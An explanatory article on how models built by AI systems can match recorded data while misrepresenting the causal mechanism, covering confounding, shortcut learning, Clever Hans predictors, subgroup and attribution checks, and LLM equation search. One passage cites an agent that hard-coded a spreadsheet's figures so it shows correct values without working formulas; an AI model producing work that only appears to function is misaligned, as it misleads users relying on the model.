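# Detecting when an AI-built model fits the numbers but not the underlying mechanism

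## What it means to fit the numbers but not the mechanism

A quantitative model is a rule that calculates some numbers from others, such as loan losses from interest rates or blood pressure from a drug dose. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write prose, formulas and code, now build many such models. They often work as agents, completing the task in steps with tools such as a code interpreter. Reviewers tend to judge the result by its fit, meaning how closely its outputs match known figures. But a model can match every figure on record and still misrepresent the mechanism, the real process by which changes in some quantities produce changes in others. The error may stay hidden until someone asks what would happen if something changed.

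Human experts also build well-fitting models around wrong mechanisms, as van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) point out in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*. In their view, the difference now is that AI-built models may not involve a trained modeller, who would ask whether some other structure explains the data equally well.

### Two equations for the same sales

Suppose a company has records for four periods. Advertising and a seasonal index both take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and sales are 15, 20, 25 and 30. An AI system asked to model sales could reasonably return either "sales = 10 + 5 × advertising" or "sales = 10 + 5 × season".

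| | Advertising | Season | Recorded sales | Advertising equation | Season equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Period 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Period 3 | 3 | 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Period 4 | 4 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Period 5 | 5 | 5 | kept back | 35 | 35 |
| Advertising set to 4 in season 1 | 4 | 1 | none | 30 | 15 |

A history check runs the recorded inputs back through a model to see whether it reproduces the recorded outcomes (banks call a common form of this back-testing). Both equations reproduce them perfectly. A held-out test compares a model's outputs with data kept back while it was built, such as period 5. Both equations predict sales of 35 for that period, so they will score the same whatever sales turn out to be.

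The last row of the table is a different sort of test, in which someone sets advertising to 4 while the season stays at 1. This is an intervention, which means setting one quantity to a chosen value so that only the things it affects change. A what-if question is a question about the outcome of a stated intervention, and the two equations' answers to this one differ by a factor of two. No recorded period combines heavy advertising with a low season, so no one can tell from the company's files which answer is right.

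Far more than two equations fit the data. Any equation of the form "sales = 10 + a × advertising + b × season" fits exactly as long as a + b = 5, and its answer to the what-if question is 15 + 3a. That answer is 30 if a = 5, 15 if a = 0, and 12 if a = −1, which would mean that advertising puts customers off. The data determine only the sum of a and b. Ten thousand more periods in which advertising and season rise and fall together would not help. Van Aalst and colleagues make the general point that more samples of the same kind cannot distinguish between models that predict those samples identically. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, and hydrologists call a closely related problem equifinality.

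### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose the marketing department follows the calendar and its advertising has no effect on sales. Two rules generate the record: advertising = season, and sales = 10 + 5 × season. Someone who sees advertising at 4 can correctly infer that the season is 4 and expect sales of 30. But if they set advertising to 4 in season 1, they override the first rule while the second still holds, so sales are 15.

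Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, uses different notation for observing a value and enforcing it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability if someone enforced X = x on every case. To compute the second, Pearl represents each mechanism as a separate function, replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x, and leaves the others unchanged. This assumes that the mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that replacing one does not alter the rest.

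*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a minimal example of the gap, with a machine-checked proof. A hidden cause U equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy U. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y = 1 unchanged at p. A common cause like U, which makes one quantity seem to affect another, is called a confounder. In the sales example, the confounder is the season.

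Observing X and setting X sometimes give the same answer about Y. Pearl derives this for the case where everything else that influences Y is independent of X, as when a coin toss decides who gets a treatment. Without the coin toss, the independence is an assumption about causes, and records alone cannot confirm it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version, showing that for almost all systems, in a precise mathematical sense, observational data underdetermine the answers to questions about interventions. Combining the data with partial knowledge of what can affect what is often enough to determine an effect, but that knowledge has to come from something other than the model's fit to the data.

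eBay ran the advertising example for real. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, first estimated the return on the company's search advertising in the usual way, by regressing sales on spending, and got more than 4,100%. Controls for time and region brought the figure down to a mere 1,400% or so. The trouble is that eBay paid per click, and many of the people clicking were regular customers who would have bought anyway, so the intention to buy drove up spending and sales together. The company then stopped bidding on all search terms that did not contain its own name, in 68 of the 210 US market areas, for 60 days. Using that experiment, Blake and colleagues estimated a return of −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. The controls were a sensible attempt at removing the confounder, and they still left the answer with the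 wrong sign.

### How this differs from overfitting and from bad inputs

Fitting the numbers but not the mechanism is different from overfitting, in which a model follows accidents of the data it was built on. A third sales equation, "sales = 10 + 5 × season + (season − 1)(season − 2)(season − 3)(season − 4)", shows the difference. The last term is zero in all four recorded periods, so the fit is again perfect. In period 5 the term equals 24 and the equation predicts 59. If actual sales are 35, this equation fails the held-out test, while the advertising and season equations both pass.

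Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, define this distinction precisely. They treat each mechanism as a table with one cell for every combination of inputs. Some combinations missing from the training data could still turn up in ordinary records, so held-out data can reveal mistakes there. Others occur only when somebody intervenes, and models that differ only on those make identical predictions on any observational record, however long. A method that learns only from observation receives the same data whichever of these models is true. If two such models disagree on some share of the possible interventions, the method's expected error rate across all possible interventions is therefore at least half that share in the worst case.

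An image experiment by Khanzadeh and colleagues shows how large the hidden error can be. They trained networks on 60,000 images of digits in which the ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images, so they had not overfitted in the ordinary sense. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' actual shapes on 26% of the edits, exactly as often as labels based on colour would.

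The free split between a and b can also occur in models of physical systems. In *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026), models learned how a simulated material responds to temperature and moisture. Temperature and moisture varied together in the observational training data, and models trained on it divided the material's expansion between them wrongly. With every candidate link left in, these models were off by 2.9 to 3.6% in a hot, dry climate, which matched the training pattern, but their mean error was 13.9% in a hot, humid climate. Models trained on interventional data stayed within 3.2% in both climates.

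Goodness of fit can even favour a wrong mechanism over the right one. Van Aalst and colleagues simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure and fitted regressions with different sets of inputs. The best-fitting set included a variable influenced both by hidden causes of the dose and by hidden causes of the blood pressure. Including it created an association between dose and blood pressure that had nothing to do with the drug, and the model predicted that a higher dose would raise blood pressure. An agent that picks its inputs by goodness of fit would choose this model over the correct one. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence for a proposed mechanism, whereas a bad fit is strong evidence against it, although the fault may lie in a side assumption.

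The reverse failure is a model with the right mechanism but wrong inputs. If the season equation is true and a clerk enters season 3 instead of 2, the equation returns 25 instead of 20. *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (Wilke, 2026) discusses a realistic case in which agents turn a single photograph of an object into an engineering simulation. The causal claims are exact for the object as the agents described it, but for the real object they are only as good as the agents' reading of the photograph. Better measurements correct this kind of error, but they would not correct the advertising equation if advertising has no effect.

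### What an AI may build, and what a reviewer can see

The way a reviewer can look for a wrong mechanism depends on the kind of model. The hardest to inspect is usually a trained predictor, a program whose internal numbers, or weights, a learning algorithm has tuned on examples. AI agents now build these predictors from start to finish. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) describes the benchmarks for that work as scoring predictions on fixed splits of competition-style data, so they reward success on a held-out test. A reviewer may see only a predictor's outputs, since commercial medical predictors, for example, are often available only through an interface that returns predictions (Liu and Yang, 2026, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*). Access to the weights may not help much. When Liu and Yang gave an LLM the weights of two neural networks,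 its approximations matched the networks' outputs barely better than when it could only query them (an R² of 0.951 against 0.947, where 1 is a perfect match).

An equation, by contrast, shows the whole model on one line, but reading the two sales equations does not reveal which is true. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested LLMs on proposing equations for scientific data and found that predictive fit did not reliably establish scientific validity.

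A reviewer can read the formula behind each cell in a spreadsheet, though there may be a great many cells. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build financial workbooks from scratch, including one that runs three linked financial statements daily for ten years. An earlier benchmark, *MBABench* (2026), shows a workbook in which the agent hard-coded the entire model, typing in numbers where formulas should calculate them. Such a sheet can display the right revenue for 2019, but that figure won't change when the user changes the price or the number of orders.

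A simulation is a program that works through a process step by step, and a reviewer can usually read its code. It is also the easiest kind of model to experiment on because, as Wilke observes, Pearl's do(X = x) just means running the program again with a changed setting. The rerun shows what the program does, which may differ from what the real process would do. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan-processing simulator that passed its check against historical data while ignoring one of its inputs.

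In a data analysis, the AI estimates a relationship from a dataset and draws a conclusion. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) decide how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which estimator to use, then submit their code and a written report. A reviewer can check that the code does what the report describes, but code that passes this check can still adjust for the wrong variables. As the blood-pressure example shows, the right choice of variables depends on what causes what.

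### When a wrong mechanism matters

Many useful models contain no real mechanism. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a barometer, which helps predict the weather but doesn't cause it. A warehouse manager ordering stock for period 5 can use either sales equation, as long as marketing keeps to its habits. Van Aalst and colleagues accept black-box models for such questions on the same condition, that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. But the marketing director needs the mechanism to decide whether to spend 4 in season 1.

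Users may not realize which of these positions they are in. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses scores that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Courts also use the scores to decide who gets supervised release, and for that decision they need to know how much supervision would change the risk. Suppose supervision would leave one defendant's risk at 60% but cut another's from 30% to 10%. If only one place is available, ranking by risk gives it to the first defendant, even though supervision would lower only the second's risk. A court may still have good reasons to prioritize the highest-risk defendants, but an accurate risk score does not show that supervision will work.

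Conditions can also change without anyone asking a what-if question. The same work cites Koepke and Robinson's term "zombie predictions" for risk scores that ignore recent reforms and so overestimate the danger. The warehouse manager faces the same risk. If the season really drives sales, forecasts from the advertising equation will go wrong once marketing stops scheduling ads by season, even though nobody in the warehouse has changed anything.

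## Trained predictors that rely on shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but is not part of the mechanism. A trained predictor can go wrong by relying on one, as the advertising equation did with advertising, but it has far more features that could be shortcuts. An image contains thousands of pixels and a hospital record may have hundreds of entries, and some of them will happen to track the answer.

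### How training produces a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the objects' position instead of their shape.

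The network learned the position shortcut through ordinary training, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Any feature that separates the labels will reduce those errors. Here the network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three fit the training data equally well, so the outcome depended on which rule this kind of network learns most easily. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple rule that works, and that the usual optimization methods also favour simple rules. The network's design can also change which rules are easy to learn. A convolutional network would not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image.

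A held-out test doesn't catch a shortcut when developers split their data at random, as they usually do. If an object's position predicts its shape in the training pictures, it also does in the test pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define shortcuts as rules that work on a random test split and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show how much a network's score can drop when a shortcut stops working. In one of their datasets, a network had to decide whether a small red square was dark or bright. In 98% of the images, the brightness of the background also indicated the correct answer. The network scored 97.5% on 200 validation images, which are held-out data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. On a test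 set where the background did not indicate the answer, it scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing. It scored 100% on the 800 training images, including 16 where the background indicated the wrong answer, which it could have memorized.

As with the sales records, more data of the same kind would not help. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a collection a hundred times larger would mostly show grass too.

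### Equally accurate models that come apart

Sometimes a model has to use a shortcut to predict its training data as accurately as possible. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the most accurate predictor on those data has to use the ink. In other cases a sound predictor fits the data, but unsound ones fit equally well. This is underspecification, and it means that two runs of the same training program can produce a good model and a bad one with the same test score.

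One epidemic model divides N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. New infections occur at the rate β × S × I/N, where β measures how readily the disease spreads. Infected people recover at the rate I/D, where D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine that difference but not β or D separately, just as the sales records determined only a + b.

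An epidemic with a transmission rate of β = 0.3 a day and an average infectious period of D = 10 days has the same early growth rate, 0.2 a day, as one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the first infected person passes the disease to β × D others on average, which is 3 people in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The standard formula for an epidemic's peak then puts about 30% of the population ill at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted models of this kind that matched the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

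D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in large neural networks by retraining each model several times, usually changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. They confirmed that the copies did equally well on ordinary held-out data, then gave them stress tests, evaluations designed to probe a particular requirement. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The ordinary test scores were little help in identifying which copies would do best on the stress tests.

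Models with nearly identical scores can differ in how strongly they associate professions with gender, which can matter to the people affected. The same researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The test sentences contained enough information to identify the person without assumptions about gender. Yet the models' preferences still correlated with the share of women in each profession, with coefficients from 0.26 to 0.51 depending on the random seeds.

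A third experiment used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the records of 703,782 patients. Hospitals usually run routine blood tests in the morning, so a test at another hour may mean that staff are already worried. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions with similar accuracy, then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in the patients' records. The test was imperfect because kidney function does vary over the day. But another version, trained without the timestamp, did just as well on held-out data, which suggests that accuracy did not require the timing shortcut.

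A reviewer who has the training code, the data and enough computing power can check a model by retraining it with new seeds. If the copies' results vary widely on a relevant stress test, that is good evidence that the data did not determine the behaviour in question. Similar results are less informative, since every copy may have learned the same shortcut, as they probably would with the ink marks. Small samples can also produce variation by chance. When D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition classifiers across skin types, chance could account for most of the extra variation within groups, although one type showed signs of a real difference.

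### Clever Hans and the hospital marker

The best-known predictors that rely on shortcuts are older than today's AI systems. Researchers often call them Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of image classifier, a Fisher vector model, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognized horses very accurately, but the Fisher vector model was relying on a source tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures.

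The researchers confirmed this by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the older model's horse scores but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". The collection was a standard benchmark, and the tags had gone unnoticed because people rarely look through thousands of images one by one.

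In medicine, a shortcut can come from the way hospitals collect data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether a pneumonia detector would work at hospitals outside its training data. According to Geirhos and colleagues' account of the study, it did surprisingly badly there. The network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with that system's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

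Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 300 pneumonia cases at the first and 10 at the second. A model that reads only the token and scores every X-ray from the first hospital higher will rank a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one 78% of the time, counting ties as half. At a third hospital, where every X-ray carries the same token, it would do no better than chance.

### Hiding the part that should matter

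One simple check is to remove the part of the input that reflects the mechanism and see whether the model still predicts accurately. The reviewer needs to know which part that is and have a way to blank it out. They then compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the full input and with what guessing would achieve. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, cite work by Haynes and colleagues in which certain COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well on chest X-rays with the lungs covered. They also cite a study by Liu and colleagues that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings.

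Jouaiti and Ma then tested the idea on five other collections of clinical speech. They trained classifiers on the full recordings, on only the parts without speech, and on only the first second, which in most of the collections usually contains little or nothing from the patient. The table gives their results for one of three ways of turning sound into numbers. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.

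| Collection | What the classifier predicts | First second | Silence only | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (a speech disorder) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

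Jouaiti and Ma conclude that recording conditions may be influencing results across these collections, but the evidence is stronger for some collections than for others. It is most worrying for TORGO, where classification worked better on silence than on speech. However, TORGO has only 15 speakers and the test set was about a fifth of them, so a single speaker could change the score a lot. The two Parkinson's collections are less worrying, at least before noise removal, because full recordings gave better results than silence with all three kinds of features (though only narrowly in Neurovoz for two of them). The UCLASS result shows that a classifier can identify the recording site from background sound. A classifier could use this as a shortcut if patients and healthy volunteers came from different sites, but UCLASS contains no healthy volunteers.

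In the depression result, the scores for silence and full recordings are equal, but neither is far above the score from guessing the most common label every time, so the classifier may have learned little from either. About 76% of the people in DAIC-WOZ are not depressed, and labelling everyone "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 score of about 0.66.

Covering the lungs tests a finished model. Training a new model only on silence can show that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether a model trained on full recordings uses it. The input that remains after hiding a part may also contain information about the mechanism. Silence could include breathing, or quiet speech that the software failed to recognize as speech, and either might carry real signs of illness.

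Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing a baseline that should fail. If a program can answer questions about a film without access to it, a high score on those questions does not show that another program understands films.

### Breaking the correlation

Another approach changes the suspected shortcut while leaving evidence of the real mechanism in the input. Reviewers can collect data from somewhere the usual correlation doesn't hold, such as a hospital outside the training set, or they can edit individual inputs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari image. They need cases with known answers, or at least edits that shouldn't change the answer. They can then measure the drop in accuracy or list the predictions that changed when they shouldn't have.

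Some edits make two features of an input indicate different classes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which people see as a cat and standard networks classify as an elephant. A test like this is more informative than a fall in average accuracy because it shows which feature the network relied on. The recoloured digits in the first section were a similar test, in which the networks relied on colour over shape.

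A fall in accuracy on new data is harder to interpret. Pixelating an image destroys information as well as disrupting shortcuts, so even a model with the right mechanism would do worse. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask that a test have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out showing a network white noise. They also want tests that are difficult for most current models. That makes sense for a benchmark, but for a reviewer deciding whether to approve one model, it matters more that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model.

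Passing a stress test doesn't guarantee that a model avoids shortcuts, because each test covers only the change that someone thought to make. D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 language models on a range of stress tests for reasoning about pairs of sentences, and a model's rank on one test was usually a poor predictor of its rank on another. Results from one population also may not carry over to another. The researchers built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that were about equally accurate for British participants in a large health study, but the predictors' ranking in that group was only weakly related to their ranking among non-British participants (correlation 0.135).

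### Scoring subgroups separately

Reviewers who can't collect new data may be able to find exceptions in the data they have. If most photographs of cows show grass, a few will show a beach, and the model's accuracy on those few is more revealing than its average. The check requires a label for the suspected shortcut on every example as well as the usual label for the answer. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that they had deliberately trained on skewed data, with these results:

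| Task and shortcut | Overall accuracy, validation | Worst group, validation | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 97.5% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 94.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 92.0% | 50.0% | 38.2% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 89.3% | 54.2% | 48.1% |

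On the cancer task, the network was 99% accurate overall but almost always wrong for one group. The researchers artificially strengthened the correlation in the first four rows. They did not alter the follicle data, but performance on the worst group was also much worse than average there.

The method's weakness is that the most revealing groups are usually the smallest. In the first four validation sets, each rare group contained just two images, so the network could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on it. Delzer and Bender also used these sets to choose between repaired versions of the networks, and found that some repairs worked better with inaccurate group labels than with correct ones. They attributed this to the tiny rare groups, which made the choice unreliable. Scores on the training data can't replace a larger sample, because a network may have memorized the few exceptions in that data.

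A reviewer also has to suspect the right feature. Nobody would have divided the horse photographs by source tag before somebody noticed the tags.

### Attribution maps and clusters of them

Attribution maps can help when no one knows which shortcut to suspect. They score each part of an input for its contribution to a particular prediction. For an image, software can display the scores as a heat map. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that fed into it. The pixel scores add up to the original output. The method needs access to the weights, so it cannot be used when a supplier offers only predictions.

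The heat maps led the researchers to the source tag, and a quick edit confirmed that the model relied on it. But a heat map shows where the important pixels are, and a person still has to work out what about them mattered. This is easy for a tag in the corner but much harder for a colour cast, which covers the same pixels as the tissue a pathologist would examine. Maps for a few images can also give false reassurance. Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so a reviewer who looked at a handful could easily have missed the shortcut.

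Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) tries to solve the second problem by grouping maps across a whole dataset. It computes a map for every image, measures how similar the maps are, and places images with similar maps close together. A person then inspects the clusters. For the older horse classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues found four clusters. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two contained source tags, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

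SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network's developers had padded the pictures to make them square, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue like the sky. The network was using the padding to recognize aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier inspected heat maps by hand for all 20 types of object.

Delzer and Bender had less success with SpRAy in 2026. They tried to use it to recover the groups in nine skewed datasets and failed to get usable labels for four of them. It was nearly perfect when the shortcut was background brightness, but when the shortcut was the strength of a watermark, only 20% of the 30 images it put in one rare group belonged there. To get even these results, the researchers had to plot the images under many different settings and draw the group boundaries by eye, because automatic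 clustering almost never gave usable groups. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have got the same results.

The clusters Delzer and Bender found with SpRAy sometimes reflected something other than the main problem. In the tissue images, SpRAy separated out a few pictures with a black bar across them, and in the photographs of faces it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. These may have been real shortcuts that the researchers accidentally created when selecting the images. If so, SpRAy worked as intended, but a reviewer would still have missed the main problem. SpRAy may do better with more data, since Delzer and Bender used only 1,000 images in most cases and only ten in each of the rarest groups. The clarity of the heat maps was not a reliable sign of success, because some clear maps produced poor clusters and some murky ones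 produced good clusters.

Counterfactual explanations are an alternative. Software makes a small, realistic change to an image, just enough to change the model's answer, and a person looks at what changed. Delzer and Bender show one pair of images in which the answer went from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the mouth had changed, and another in which the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became bolder. This is easier to interpret than a heat map because it shows the feature itself. But the method requires training an image generator that avoids tiny, meaningless changes that fool the network, and an expert has to judge the results. These experiments replaced the expert with a second network trained on balanced data. An ordinary reviewer would not have such a network.

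### Learned detectors and screens of the data

More recently, researchers have tried to automate the search. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, train a small detector on a model's mistakes. Suppose a model correctly labels a bird on a lake as a waterbird, but gives the same label to a land bird photographed on a lake. Because the birds are of different types, something else the pictures share must be producing the label. The detector searches the model's internal representation of each picture, a long list of numbers, for a small set of directions that are enough by themselves to produce the shared label. Zheng and colleagues then retrain the model's last layer so that those directions no longer predict the label.

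This method doesn't need anyone to name or label the shortcut, but it needs the model's weights and a set of labelled examples that the model hasn't seen. The shortcut must give the wrong answer on some of those examples. If every land bird in the set stands on land, the model won't make the mistakes that reveal the shortcut. The output is also hard to check, because a direction in a list of numbers has no name like "water". The detector could also pick up a useful feature, such as a beak shape that two kinds of bird share but that still helps to identify one of them. Someone must also choose the number of directions, and too few may miss the shortcut while too many may include irrelevant information.

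*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts in the data rather than in the model. Its tool, BiasSeeker, is for classifiers that identify the app or activity behind encrypted internet traffic. BiasSeeker ranks the fields in a data packet by how strongly each is associated with the label, and an expert then decides which of the top fields the classifier shouldn't use. Timestamps, for example, can reveal which app produced the traffic in one dataset but be useless in the next. The expert is needed because a real cause will also be strongly associated with the label, so the ranking alone can't distinguish it from a shortcut.

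Wang and colleagues argue that a screen like this should find any feature a model exploits as a shortcut, because the feature must show some association with the label. That holds for features that work alone, but the shortcut in the stars and moons example depended on two features together. Stars appeared at the top right and bottom left, so neither vertical nor horizontal position alone indicated an object's shape, but the combination did. A screen that checked the two positions separately would have flagged neither.

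A suspicious feature can't always be removed safely once it is found. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, study methods that penalize a model for relying on features outside a list of known causes. These methods can cause problems when a shortcut is closely correlated with a real cause that isn't on the list. One common penalty favours models that use few features, and if the two are perfectly correlated, it may keep the shortcut and drop the cause. Another shrinks the weight on both, so the model relies less on the shortcut but also less on the cause. As with advertising and season, someone has to find or create cases in which one feature changes without the other.

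## Fitted equations and the laws behind them

An equation is easier to inspect than a trained predictor, but it can still be wrong. Suppose someone hangs weights from a spring and measures how far it stretches. A straight line, "stretch = 1.99 × weight", fits the measurements closely. A cubic equation, "stretch = 2 − 1.15 × weight + 1.45 × weight² − 0.2 × weight³", fits them perfectly.

| Weight (kg) | Measured stretch (cm) | Straight line | Cubic |
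|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.99 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.98 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 5.97 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 7.96 | 7.8 |
| 2.5 | none | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | none | 15.92 | −16.8 |

The straight line is Hooke's law, and the cubic fits the measurement errors. A held-out measurement at 2.5 kg would hardly distinguish them, because their predictions there differ by less than a millimetre. But the cubic predicts that the spring stretches 2 cm with no load and shrinks by 16.8 cm under 8 kg.

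### How an LLM searches for an equation

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a dataset. Many LLM-based searches follow the loop used in *LLM-SR* (2024). The LLM reads a description of the variables and writes a formula with placeholders for the constants, such as "stretch = a × weight + b × weight²". An ordinary optimization program finds the values of a and b that fit best. The system then scores each formula by its error, keeps the best ones and includes them as examples in later prompts. Wang, Li and colleagues ran this loop for 2,500 rounds in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026).

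If error on the data is the only score, an extra term can never make the best fit worse, because the optimizer can always set its constant to zero. The extra term usually fits some of the noise in the data, so the error falls a little. The search therefore drifts towards flexible formulas, whether or not their terms mean anything. In Wang and colleagues' logs, the LLM-SR method often got stuck on low-error equations with terms that made no physical sense.

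An equation can fit the data closely without having the correct form. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) is a set of 239 problems with known equations, and Wang and colleagues tried the LLM-SR method on its materials-science problems. The equation it found was within 10% of the right value at every test point on 88% of these problems, but had the right form on only 4%.

Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026), in *Think like a Scientist*, compared LLM-SR with PySR, a program that searches for equations without an LLM and penalizes complicated formulas as well as errors. On 111 problems, LLM-SR's average error was about a thirtieth of PySR's (0.009 against 0.282), but it found the right equation on only 31.5% of problems, against PySR's 37.8%. A few very bad fits raised PySR's average error, so the averages exaggerate the difference in fit. Yang and colleagues suspect that LLM-SR returns an accurate approximation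 when the exact formula is hard to find. Both comparisons used small or older LLMs, and current ones would probably find more of the equations.

One remedy is to score formulas on more than their error. Wang and colleagues penalize long formulas, mismatched units and violations of known physical limits, and they retrain the LLM on these scores during the search. They apply the physical penalties only once a formula fits reasonably well, to avoid discarding promising forms too early. This approach raised the share of correct forms on the materials problems from 4% to 12%, still far below the 92% that fitted the data to within 10%.

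A single error score also doesn't show which term is at fault. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) scores each term by how much the error on validation data rises when that term's weight is set to zero and the other weights are left unchanged. The system keeps the six highest-scoring terms. A reviewer can use the same method to find terms that contribute nothing to a finished equation, but a term that improves predictions may not be part of the mechanism. In "sales = 10 + 2.5 × advertising + 2.5 × season", deleting either term this way makes the fit much worse, even if advertising has no effect on sales.

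In one case, Saveliev and colleagues went beyond fit and ran a laboratory experiment. Their system had proposed a link between DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, and pauses in the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. The researchers treated cells to test the link, and the results supported it.

### Scoring fit and scientific validity separately

In September 2026, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* introduced SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. The benchmark draws on 381 papers and about 8 million data points. The researchers tested 14 LLMs as agents that could run Python code and had up to 30 turns to submit a formula.

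The benchmark has two settings. In SciLaws-Real, agents work from existing data, and each formula receives one score for fit and another for scientific validity. The fit score compares the formula's error on held-out data with that of the best published formula:

fit = 1 − ½ × (error of the submitted formula ÷ error of the best published formula)

A formula with no error scores 1, one with the same error as the published formula scores 0.5, and one with at least twice that error scores 0. Some problems use R² instead of error, and the score is then 0.5 + ½ × (R² − R²ₚ) ÷ (1 − R²ₚ), where R²ₚ is the published formula's R². If the published formula has an R² of 0.8 and the new one reaches 0.9, the score is 0.75.

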